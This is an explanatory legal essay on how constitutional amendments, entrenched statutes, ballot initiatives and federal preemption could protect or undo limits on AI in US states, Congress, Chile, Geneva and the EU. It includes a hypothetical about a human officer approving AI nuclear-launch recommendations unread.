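In mid-April the bill was before the Senate's judiciary and public safety committee. It called for a vote at the November 2026 election, so unless both houses passed it in time, its supporters will need a new bill in the legislature that convenes in January 2027. Minnesota's amendment procedure is fairly easy by American standards. A simple majority of each house can send an amendment to the voters, and it passes if a majority of everyone voting in that election approves it, so a ballot left blank on the question counts as a no. Repealing the amendment would take the same steps.

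### California: voiding laws that AI decided

NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law made with AI in place of human decision-making would be invalid. Legislators could still use AI to do research, compare and summarize laws, and help with drafting.

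Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona representative, used ChatGPT to help write part of a bill on political deepfakes in 2024, and companies now sell AI tools made for legislative work. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would determine when AI had gone from helping people to replacing them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule has to specify which uses of AI it forbids, and for whom.

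Some uses of AI come before any drafting. After the Los Angeles wildfires of early 2025, an AI system condensed more than a thousand detailed responses from residents for California policymakers. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which has been a partner in the program, presents this as an aid to human judgment. A related exercise with public employees let officials trace recommendations back to individual comments. But if such a summary leaves out a complaint and no official goes back to the originals, nobody in the legislature considers that complaint. It is hard to say whether the AI has then replaced a human decision or only influenced one.

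Krell's remedy would make this vagueness more harmful. Anyone facing a fine or a prison sentence under a new law would have a reason to argue that AI had really made it. The court would then need evidence about how legislators and their staff worked, which legislatures usually resist giving. Many American courts also refuse to examine how a properly signed bill passed. The amendment would have little effect unless they abandoned that practice, which could put many laws in doubt.

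Staff members already write much of the text that legislators vote on, and lobbyists often supply whole bills. Krell's rule as described would let stand a bill that a lobbyist wrote and nobody read, but might invalidate the same text if a chatbot wrote it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks legislators who rely too heavily on AI may stop thinking problems through, but that AI could also reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

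The amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each house (54 of 80 Assembly members and 27 of 40 senators) and then from a majority of voters. Legislators and voters could repeal it the same way. California also lets citizens put constitutional amendments on the ballot by petition, so voters could remove the rule without the legislature.

### The clauses in Chile and Geneva

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their life and physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. The first requirement reads much like the Greek clause.

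The Chilean amendment has already led to a court order. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, bought a headset that records the brain's electrical signals. The American manufacturer, Emotiv, stored the data, and Girardi sued. A lower court rejected the case, but in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

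This was possible because the new words are part of the constitution's guarantee of life and physical and mental integrity, which Chileans can defend through a fast-track lawsuit. The court also relied on the right to privacy and on rules about scientific research, so Girardi might have won without the amendment. Still, the case suggests that a vague aim can gain some force when attached to an individual right. A Greek court could conceivably read Article 5B together with the personal freedoms in Article 5 and reach a similar result.

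Voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to digital integrity to the cantonal constitution in June 2023, with about 94 percent in favor. The right includes online security, protection against abusive processing of personal data, a right to be forgotten and a right to a life offline. A person could plausibly invoke it if a cantonal office forced them to apply for a permit online. No ruling under the Geneva clause has become as well known as the Chilean ruling.

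Neither clause has to define AI, because each protects something about a person, whatever technology threatens it. That makes the clauses less likely to become outdated, but it also limits what they can prevent. An AI system could take over a decision about war without affecting anyone's brain data or online privacy.

| Clause | What it does | Who could use it in court | What a later majority needs to reverse it |
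|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, Article 5B (pending) | States an aim | People in disputes over AI-based decisions, with little to enforce | Two parliaments, with 180 votes in at least one and 151 in the other |
| Minnesota, SF 4114 (proposed) | Denies a right | The state, or people suing AI companies, as an answer to a free-speech defense | A majority of each house, then of everyone voting in the election |
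| California, Krell's amendment (proposed) | Forbids a use and voids the resulting law | Probably anyone the law burdens | Two-thirds of each house, or a petition; then a majority of voters |
| Geneva, digital integrity (2023) | Grants a right | Individuals, mainly against the canton | A majority of voters |
| Chile, brain data (2021) | States an aim and protects a right | Individuals, including against companies | Four-sevenths of the members of each house |

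### Four ways to define the protected category

An entrenchment clause shields a named subject, the protected category, from change. The Corwin Amendment protected "domestic institutions" but did not define the term. Drafters of an AI limit could define the protected category by technique, computing power, function, or the decision they want to keep for humans.

The European Union's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI by technique, listing machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods, but the final law of 2024 dropped the list. "Statistical methods" is broad enough to cover an ordinary sales forecast. A clause limited to neural networks would have the opposite problem, because it would miss whatever replaces them. The draft would have let the European Commission update its list, but a constitution normally has no equivalent way to keep a list current.

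Computing power looks more precise because it's a number. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability halves every year. After *t* years, a model as capable as one at the threshold today would need

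C(t) = 10²⁶ / 2^t

operations. That is about 10²³ after ten years, a thousandth of the threshold, so a developer could build what the drafters feared and stay far below the line. The drafters of SB 53 saw the general problem. Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, notes that the state's attorney general could have updated the definition of a "large developer" as technology advanced.

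Computing power is also a poor basis for a deployment limit, because it measures how a system was built rather than how it is used. A program that launches missiles when a few sensors give the same reading needs almost no computing power.

A definition based on what a system does ages better than one based on how it is built. The final EU law defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This should still cover systems built on methods that nobody has invented yet, but it also covers spam filters and probably some spell-checkers. A statute can use a broad definition and then exempt the harmless cases or give them lighter duties, as the EU law does. A one-sentence constitutional clause like Minnesota's has no such provisions to offset a broad definition.

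The last approach defines what a human must do, with little or no mention of AI. KQED's *California has 30 new proposals to rein in AI* describes AB 1018, a bill that partly follows this approach. It names the decisions that matter, such as those on jobs, housing and criminal sentences, and would let people appeal when an AI model makes them. A nuclear clause of this kind could read: "Only a human being may decide to use a nuclear weapon." It would cover a neural network, a simple sensor trigger and any later invention equally well, which makes this approach the best of the four for a rule meant to last. However, the clause's effect would depend on what counts as deciding.

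### The officer who approves everything unread

Imagine an AI system that evaluates warnings of an attack and recommends whether to launch nuclear weapons. An officer with legal authority must confirm each recommendation. In 500 drills, the officer has confirmed every recommendation within seconds, without opening the report behind it.

| Definition | Does it cover the system? | Does the officer's approval matter? |
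|---|---|---|
| Technique | Yes, if the clause lists the method | The definition gives no answer |
| Computing power | Only if training passed the threshold | The definition gives no answer |
| Function | Yes, since a recommendation is enough | Not for coverage, but a ban on AI "deciding" still needs a test |
| Human decision reserved | It makes no difference what the system is | Yes, the whole case turns on it |

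The first three definitions identify AI systems, so a court cannot use them to determine who made a decision. Under the fourth, the court has to determine this, and it could do so in two ways. The court could ask only whether an authorized human gave the final command. That test is easy to apply, and the officer passes it, but so would almost any arrangement in which a human presses a confirm button. Or the court could ask whether the human really considered the matter, a test the officer fails.

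European data protection law has moved toward the stricter test. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and regulators have advised that the rule still applies when human involvement is only token. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on the score. On that reasoning, the AI system's recommendation might count as the decision even though the officer made the final choice.

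The stricter test needs evidence, and a perfect record of approvals is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that the system is wrong in 1 percent of drills, and that a careful officer would catch 60 percent of the errors and never object by mistake. The chance that this careful officer would approve all 500 recommendations is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.6)^500 ≈ 5%

so 500 approvals in a row would be good grounds for suspicion. If the system improves until it is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 74 percent, and the record no longer says much. As AI systems get better, careful and careless approval become harder to tell apart from the outside. Supervisors could insert deliberate errors into drills to see whether the officer notices, or record how long the officer spends on each report. Such rules are too detailed for most constitutions and would probably end up in statutes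 or military orders. An ordinary majority or the Pentagon would then control what "decide" means in practice, much as Congress changed the meaning of "intoxicating" in 1933 by legalizing beer.

Krell's amendment would raise the same question, but about more people. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes to pass the California Assembly. If an AI system wrote the bill and 30 of the 41 members who voted for it never read it, a court would have to decide whether the 11 who had read it were enough.

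Under Krell's earlier law, AB 316, a court doesn't need to determine how far a human was involved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* explains that someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim for damages by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This works well when a victim can claim compensation afterward, but it would be little use after a nuclear launch.

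The test clause works worst in the case of the officer because it restricts only future amendments. Supporters of automation could propose an amendment that lets Congress set up the system described above, with a human officer required to confirm every launch. A court would probably find no conflict, since the officer would formally make the decision. Training, time pressure and growing trust in the system would later lead officers to approve everything unread, but the clause could not forbid this because it would happen without a new amendment.

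## Ordinary laws that try to bind later legislatures

Most detailed limits on AI will be ordinary statutes, which a later majority can normally repeal. Lawmakers have sometimes tried to prevent this by writing a stricter repeal rule into the statute. Suppose Congress banned AI systems from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons and required a two-thirds vote of each house to lift the ban. Under the traditional doctrine, a later Congress could still lift it by a simple majority.

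### The traditional doctrine and its exception for contracts

William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s shaped American law, wrote that the legislature is "always of equal, always of absolute authority", so an earlier Parliament has no authority over a later one. A. V. Dicey, the leading Victorian writer on the British constitution, wrote in 1885, "There is no law that Parliament cannot change." When two statutes conflict, courts apply the later one.

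Dicey knew of awkward cases in the acts that united England with Scotland, and later Great Britain with Ireland, which contained terms meant to be permanent. Parliament overrode some of these terms in the nineteenth century, and Dicey concluded that such terms cannot bind. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, draw nearly the opposite lesson, because the acts had by then lasted longer than many constitutions.

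American courts adopted the British rule. In *Ohio Life Insurance & Trust Co. v. Debolt* (1853), the Supreme Court wrote that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of sovereign powers. For example, a statute that makes a city the "permanent" capital would not stop a later legislature from moving the capital (Point of Order, *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)*, 2013). In a very similar case, the Ohio legislature "permanently" established a county seat at Canfield in 1846 and moved it to Youngstown in 1874, and the Supreme Court allowed the move.

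A legislature is freer to repeal an old law than to undo what people have already done under it. In 1795 Georgia sold about 35 million acres to land companies that had bribed most of its legislators. A newly elected legislature canceled the sale in 1796, but the companies had already resold some of the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature can repeal another's general laws, but ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from innocent later buyers, partly because the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

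This exception would do little to protect an AI limit. A ban on some use of AI gives nobody land or a contract, so its supporters would have no right to enforce after a repeal.

The exception has limits. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, then banned lotteries a few years later. The company argued that the ban broke its contract, but in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court upheld the ban, saying that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals." By the same reasoning, a state could not sell an AI company a lasting promise to leave dangerous systems unregulated. The rule that a legislature can't bind later ones makes AI limits easy to repeal, but it also keeps later legislatures free to impose them.

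### Binding through procedure

A legislature may have more success with a rule about how its successors must make certain laws. Lawyers call this a "manner and form" rule, and the leading case comes from New South Wales in Australia. In 1929 the state's conservative government feared that a future Labor government would abolish the upper house, the Legislative Council. The government therefore passed a law requiring a referendum before any bill to abolish the Council could receive royal assent. The law was self-entrenched, meaning that its own repeal also required a referendum.

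After Labor won the 1930 election, both houses passed two bills without a referendum, one repealing the requirement and the other abolishing the Council. Arthur Trethowan and other members of the Council sued to stop the government from presenting the bills for assent. The High Court of Australia ruled for them by three votes to two in 1931, and the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal, agreed in 1932. Voters rejected the Council's abolition in 1961, and it still exists.

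The New South Wales parliament could bind its successors because it was subject to a higher law. That law, a British statute of 1865, let colonial legislatures change their own powers and procedure only in the "manner and form" that existing law required. Congress is not subject to any higher statute of this kind.

The British Parliament has shown how weak such a rule can be when no higher law protects it. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two-thirds of the House of Commons, 434 members, to vote for an early election. Boris Johnson's government failed three times to reach that number in 2019. It then introduced a short bill, which needed only a simple majority, to set an election date despite the 2011 act. The bill passed by 438 to 20, with four more votes in favour than the 2011 act would have required.

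### The argument that Congress may entrench a statute

Posner and Vermeule think the traditional doctrine is a mistake. They argue that nothing in the US Constitution stops Congress from entrenching a statute and that doing so is no worse than many things Congress already does.

They argue first that entrenchment can let a government borrow more cheaply, because lenders know that its successors will need a supermajority to default. Entrenchment can also replace more wasteful commitments. For example, a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries of its resolve could station troops abroad, knowing that later governments would find it politically difficult to withdraw them. It could instead protect a large military budget with a two-thirds rule, which future majorities might prefer to the deployment.

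Posner and Vermeule's main comparison is between two ways of keeping bicycles out of a park. One legislature bans bicycles and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Another replaces the smooth paths with gravel. In either case, a later majority may want bicycles in the park and not get them, because it lacks the votes to lift the ban or won't pay to repave the paths. Posner and Vermeule ask why the two-thirds rule is unconstitutional if the gravel is constitutional.

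Defenders of entrenchment answer Blackstone's point about equal authority by arguing that if every legislature may bind its successors, all have the same formal power. They add that sunset clauses are generally accepted, even though these also constrain later legislators, who must act to keep a law past its end date.

One objection is that Article V already provides a way to bind later Congresses, and that a statute cannot substitute for an amendment. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute differs from an amendment because it could not give Congress new powers or take away constitutional rights, and a constitutional amendment could override it. They agree that Congress may not change the procedure for passing bills, but argue that entrenchment would not do so, because a simple majority could still pass a repeal. Courts would then give the repeal no effect, just as they give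 no effect to a properly passed law that violates free speech.

### Why most scholars keep the traditional rule

*Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) defends the traditional rule, arguing that the framers built it into the Constitution and that letting a simple majority entrench statutes would essentially let it pass constitutional amendments. Posner and Vermeule are right that an entrenched statute could not do everything an amendment can, but for an AI limit the difference would be small. A statute that required a two-thirds vote to repeal would restrain later Congresses much as a constitutional ban does, and its supporters would not need any state to ratify it.

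Both sides cite James Madison. In a 1790 letter to Thomas Jefferson, Madison distinguished three kinds of law: constitutions, laws that the legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. Posner and Vermeule take this as support for entrenchment. But Madison described the second kind as "involving stipulations", and the letter dealt largely with public debts. This seems closer to the exception in *Fletcher* than to a general power to entrench policy.

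*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is another direct reply to Posner and Vermeule. The democratic objection to entrenchment is clearest just after an election. A party that loses Congress in November stays in power until January, and in those weeks it could entrench its whole program against the voters who had just defeated it. Posner and Vermeule accept that a reckless majority could do great harm with entrenchment, but say it could also give away the treasury or abolish the military. They are right that a majority already has other dangerous powers, but that is a weak reason to give it another.

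The gravel comparison has a weakness too. A majority that badly wants bicycles can pay for new paths regardless of who objects. Under the two-thirds rule, a smaller majority must win over some opponents, however much it is willing to spend. Sunset clauses are also less restrictive than the two-thirds rule, because a simple majority can pass an expired law again.

Posner and Vermeule are more convincing when they say that legislatures already shape the future in ways courts tolerate. Levinson and Sachs (2015) discuss examples, including gerrymandering and the admission of new states. They call the case for policing formal entrenchment but not these practical forms "uneasy."

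Rappaport and McGinnis offer a compromise on when entrenchment would be desirable, though they think the Constitution forbids it. They would presume that entrenching a law is good policy only if the law passed by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. They reason that a high threshold tends to produce better laws, which makes up for the added danger of locking them in. An AI ban that passed 51 to 49 after a disaster would fail this test, while one that passed 70 to 30 could justify a two-thirds repeal rule.

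The courts have not followed Posner and Vermeule. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court repeated that one Congress cannot bind a later one by statute. A clause in a federal AI law requiring a supermajority to repeal it would therefore probably have no legal force.

### The payment board that Congress tried to protect

In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress made an unusually elaborate attempt to protect a statute from later Congresses. The act created the 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow spending on Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. If spending per patient grew faster than a target, the board would propose savings, which the health secretary would have to carry out unless Congress passed a law replacing them.

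*The Independent Payment Advisory Board*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes two protections. First, the act tried to stop either house from considering any bill that changed the board's proposals without saving as much money, and the Senate could waive this rule only by a vote of three-fifths of its members. Second, the act set out a special resolution for ending the automatic process. A member had to introduce the resolution by February 1, 2017, with a prescribed title and a single prescribed sentence. It then needed the votes of three-fifths of all members in both houses, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto.

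The first layer was weak because each house controls its own procedure, even when a statute sets it out. In January 2013 the House of Representatives adopted rules declaring that the act's restrictions on considering such bills would not apply during that Congress. It did the same in 2015 and 2017. The Senate took no such step.

Opponents also challenged the board in court. Eric Novack, an orthopedic surgeon in Arizona, argued that Congress had given the board too much of its own lawmaking power, and the litigation also raised the issue of entrenchment. A district judge rejected the lawmaking claim. In *Coons v. Lew* (2014), the Ninth Circuit threw out that ruling without deciding who was right. It held that Novack had sued too early, because the board could not recommend cuts to payments like his before 2019 and might never do so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015.

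The board never had any members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), presidents nominated nobody because Medicare spending never grew fast enough to trigger the process. By 2017, officials did not expect spending to grow that fast before 2021.

Members of both parties introduced the special resolution in time, but Congress did not pass it. LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017) records that one version, with 25 Republican sponsors, died in a Senate committee. In November 2017 the House passed an ordinary repeal bill instead, by 307 votes to 111. Congress abolished the board in February 2018 through one section of a large budget act.

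| | What the special resolution required | How Congress repealed the board |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Enactment by August 15, 2017 | February 9, 2018 |
| Form | One prescribed sentence | A section of a budget act |
| House | 261 votes, with every seat filled | 240 votes |
| Senate | 60 votes, with every seat filled | 71 votes |

The repeal missed the deadline, took a different form and fell 21 votes short of three-fifths of the House. Nobody seriously disputed that it was valid. Some lawyers had always read the special resolution as only a fast track that left Congress free to repeal the board in the usual way, so the episode does not amount to a court ruling against entrenchment.

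It was also an easy test, because the board had few defenders. Grealy (2017) told Congress in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program* that nearly 800 organizations had signed a letter calling for its repeal. Cost may have been a more practical obstacle to repeal, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would add $17.5 billion to Medicare spending between 2022 and 2027. An AI limit that saved the government money would have similar protection, but most limits would not save it money.

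### California's initiative statutes

Laws that voters pass directly can have stronger protection. In California, the legislature cannot amend or repeal an initiative statute without another public vote, unless the measure allows it. This rule binds the legislature because it is in the state constitution. Getting an initiative statute on the 2026 ballot required 546,651 signatures, compared with 874,641 for a constitutional amendment.

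How well a measure is protected depends on which amendments it allows and how large a vote they need. Proposition 22 of 2020, which let companies such as Uber treat drivers as independent contractors, allows some amendments by a seven-eighths vote of each house. Proposition 24, a privacy law voters passed the same day, allows amendments by a simple majority if they further its purpose of protecting privacy.

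Courts enforce limits on how legislatures can amend ballot measures. California's Proposition 103 of 1988, on insurance rates, let the legislature amend it only by a two-thirds vote of each house and only to further its purposes. The legislature later exempted one type of insurance, and the state Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995. An AI measure could use the same wording to let legislators update a definition but not weaken the ban. Judges would then have to decide which changes weaken the ban.

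Proposition 24 already gives AI rules some protection. It created a privacy agency with the power to regulate automated decision-making, and from January 2027 the agency's rules let people opt out of some uses of the technology. The legislature cannot easily take away the agency's power, but the agency can rewrite its own rules.

The main attempt to put AI limits on California's 2026 ballot came from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. They had filed competing measures on children's use of chatbots, which they merged in January 2026. They then dropped the ballot campaign and sought a bill in the legislature instead. A bill is faster and cheaper to pass than a ballot measure, but legislators can repeal the resulting law without asking voters.

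The sponsors of a Colorado AI initiative withdrew it before its first official hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *2025-2026 #370 AI Regulation*. Colorado's legislature can amend an initiative statute like any other, so a public vote would have given a statutory measure little protection. California protects initiative statutes from legislators, but a simple majority of voters can still repeal one at the next election.

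### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law had no special protection from repeal, and legislators replaced it before it took effect.

It was due to start in February 2026. In 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, and the following spring they wrote a new law to replace it. The state also faced a federal lawsuit over the old law. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that the attorney general had said he would not enforce the old law while the replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the litigation delays it.

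The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination. It also removes two of the old law's heaviest requirements, risk management programs and yearly impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The remaining duties mostly concern transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights. They apply when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*). This wording would at least cover a loan officer who relies heavily on a machine's recommendation.

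The push to replace the 2024 law came from people who had helped enact it, not from a hostile new majority. Polis signed it and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), spent the next two years urging legislators to revise it. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original and the replacement. The House passed the replacement 57 to 6 (PPC Land, 2026), so a two-thirds rule would not have saved the old law on that vote. A stricter rule might still have changed the bargaining, since supporters of the old law would have had less reason to settle for a weaker one.

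### The European Union postpones its own duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is harder to amend than a typical national law. Normally only the European Commission can propose a change, which then needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. But the same procedure applies to most EU laws, so the act is not entrenched.

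The act's outright bans, including one on some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The largest set of duties, for high-risk systems, was due to follow in August 2026. But the technical standards companies needed were running late, and industry and several governments wanted a delay.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. It also proposed ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, and having governments encourage staff training instead. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates for the high-risk duties: December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

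This revision left the existing bans largely intact but relaxed the duties that had not yet started. Colorado's law also had not taken effect when legislators replaced it. These are only two cases, but the pattern makes sense because before a law starts, companies can argue about the cost of complying, while few people have yet benefited from it. Supporters of an AI limit might therefore gain more from an early start date than from a supermajority clause that courts would ignore.

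### What US law says about AI and nuclear weapons

Congress has already legislated on the subject of the test clause, though in weak terms. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, enacted in December 2024, includes a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

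The statement assumes that the president makes the decision and people then carry it out. It does not specify how far the president may rely on an AI system's advice, and an officer who approves every recommendation unread would arguably satisfy it, since pressing a button is a positive human action. The word "should" also makes the statement a poor basis for a lawsuit or prosecution.

In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House proposed a stricter bill, which would have banned federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass it. A spending ban would have been more forceful than a policy statement because officials who spend money in violation of a statute can face discipline or prosecution.

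Congress could easily reverse either version. It passes a defense authorization act every year, usually more than a thousand pages long, and one sentence in a later act could delete or rewrite the policy. A president who wanted more automation might not need Congress to change the law, because the current wording leaves so much room for interpretation.

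## Shielding state AI limits from federal law

California's voters can protect an AI law from their own legislature because the state constitution overrides state statutes. But under the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the US Constitution, valid federal law is "the supreme Law of the Land" and overrides both state constitutions and state statutes. Even if a state required a two-thirds vote of its legislature and a statewide vote to lift a ban on some use of AI, Congress could make the ban unenforceable by passing an ordinary bill.

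California voters legalized medical marijuana in 1996 with an initiative statute that legislators could not repeal on their own. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could still ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Congress has power over commerce among the states, and the Court reasoned that home growing, taken as a whole, affects the national market. Congress's power over an AI service that a company sells in all 50 states is much clearer.

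### Preemption and commandeering

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A state might, for example, forbid lenders from rejecting a home loan on an AI system's recommendation unless a human has reviewed the file. Express preemption would occur if Congress passed an act barring states from enforcing such a rule. Field preemption would occur if Congress regulated automated lending so thoroughly that courts found no room left for state rules. Conflict preemption would occur if a federal act didn't mention state law but required something of lenders that the state's rule made impossible or seriously obstructed.

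A state's reasons for a law can decide whether it survives a challenge under federal law. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear power plants, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new plants. The state had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that plants without a permanent place for their waste could become very expensive. A state AI limit might likewise stand a better chance if its drafters justify it as consumer protection rather than national security.

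States do have one firm protection. The rule against commandeering bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. The leading case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey's voters later amended the state constitution to allow it, and the legislature then tried to legalize it. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law, holding that Congress can neither order a state legislature to pass a law nor forbid it to pass one.

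After *Murphy*, a federal statute can still preempt state law if it rests on one of Congress's listed powers and is best read as regulating private parties. The Court's example was a 1978 act that bars states from enforcing laws on airline fares and routes. The act is worded as a ban on states, but in effect it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. The sports betting law gave private parties no such right and put no duty on them.

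So Congress could not order California to repeal SB 53, its law on the largest AI developers, or make the state's attorney general enforce a federal AI law. But it could give developers a right to ignore SB 53, which for them would be almost the same as repeal. The rule is more useful to a state that doesn't want to regulate AI, because Congress cannot make its legislature pass restrictions or its officials carry out inspections.

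### What is law and what is only proposed

In May 2025, the House of Representatives made the first big attempt at AI preemption when it passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws specific to AI, as part of a tax and spending bill. Senators tied the ban to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Opponents could have argued under *Murphy* that the ban regulated only the states, because it set almost no federal rules for AI. Supporters could have answered that it freed companies from state control, as the airline act does, and this seems the better argument, though no court had to decide.

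By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress left preemption out of that year's defense bill, and on December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The order required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program.

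Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president cannot eliminate state laws. He is right about the order itself, which instructs federal officials and repeals nothing. But a state may soften a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep federal funding. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have added some pressure, although the governor already wanted changes.

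The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The theory comes from the executive order and holds that a state could force a company to deceive its customers by altering an AI system's truthful output. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An agency can sometimes preempt state law through a formal regulation, but in a policy statement it mostly explains how it reads existing law, and courts can disagree.

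| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Removed by the Senate | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Leads to lawsuits and funding decisions, but overrides nothing by itself |
| White House framework | Advice to Congress | None |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | None unless courts accept its theory |
| Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's 2024 act | No ruling before Colorado replaced the act | No precedent |
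| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A bill in committee | None unless enacted |
| Floor preemption | A summary of a planned revision of that bill | None unless enacted |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first version, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would preempt. The document described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the bill did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great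 American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three safety laws.

The sponsors spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the result on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Section 9, in the text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

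- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- audits and verification of that work by outsiders
- reports to governments about safety and security incidents

Under four savings clauses, states may still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' purchase and use of AI. A state's deployment limit would therefore usually survive. The loan rule above would survive because it regulates how a lender uses an AI system and places no requirements on the company that trained it.

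The word "new" is unclear. Read alone, it might spare laws that predate the act, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as the targets. The section bars states from enforcing covered laws as well as adopting them, which also suggests that it reaches existing laws. A court would probably take "new" to mean additional to the federal duties, but a definition would settle the question.

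The third area is broader than the other two. Its list of incidents includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation" involving an AI model of any size. Suppose a company trains a small model that advises patients on drug doses. The act's federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so this company would have none. Yet a state might break federal law by requiring the company to report failures of its safety filters. A court could avoid this result by relying on the heading's reference to "frontier AI". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised a similar worry about patients and consumers.

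ARI also objects to the timing. State laws would give way as soon as the act passed, while regulators would have 180 days to write the main federal rules, and a market of licensed auditors could take years to develop. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no sunset. A three-year limit would restore the states' power even if Congress did nothing, but under this bill a later majority would have to pass a new law to restore it.

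The bill also instructs courts on how to read other federal laws. It gives the commerce secretary power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. No other law would count as granting such authority unless it "expressly refers to this section". A later Congress could ignore this instruction. In *Dorsey* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a similar demand for express wording and held that Congress remains free to change the law by implication. Judges would still use the instruction to interpret an ambiguous later statute.

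### Floor preemption and the November elections

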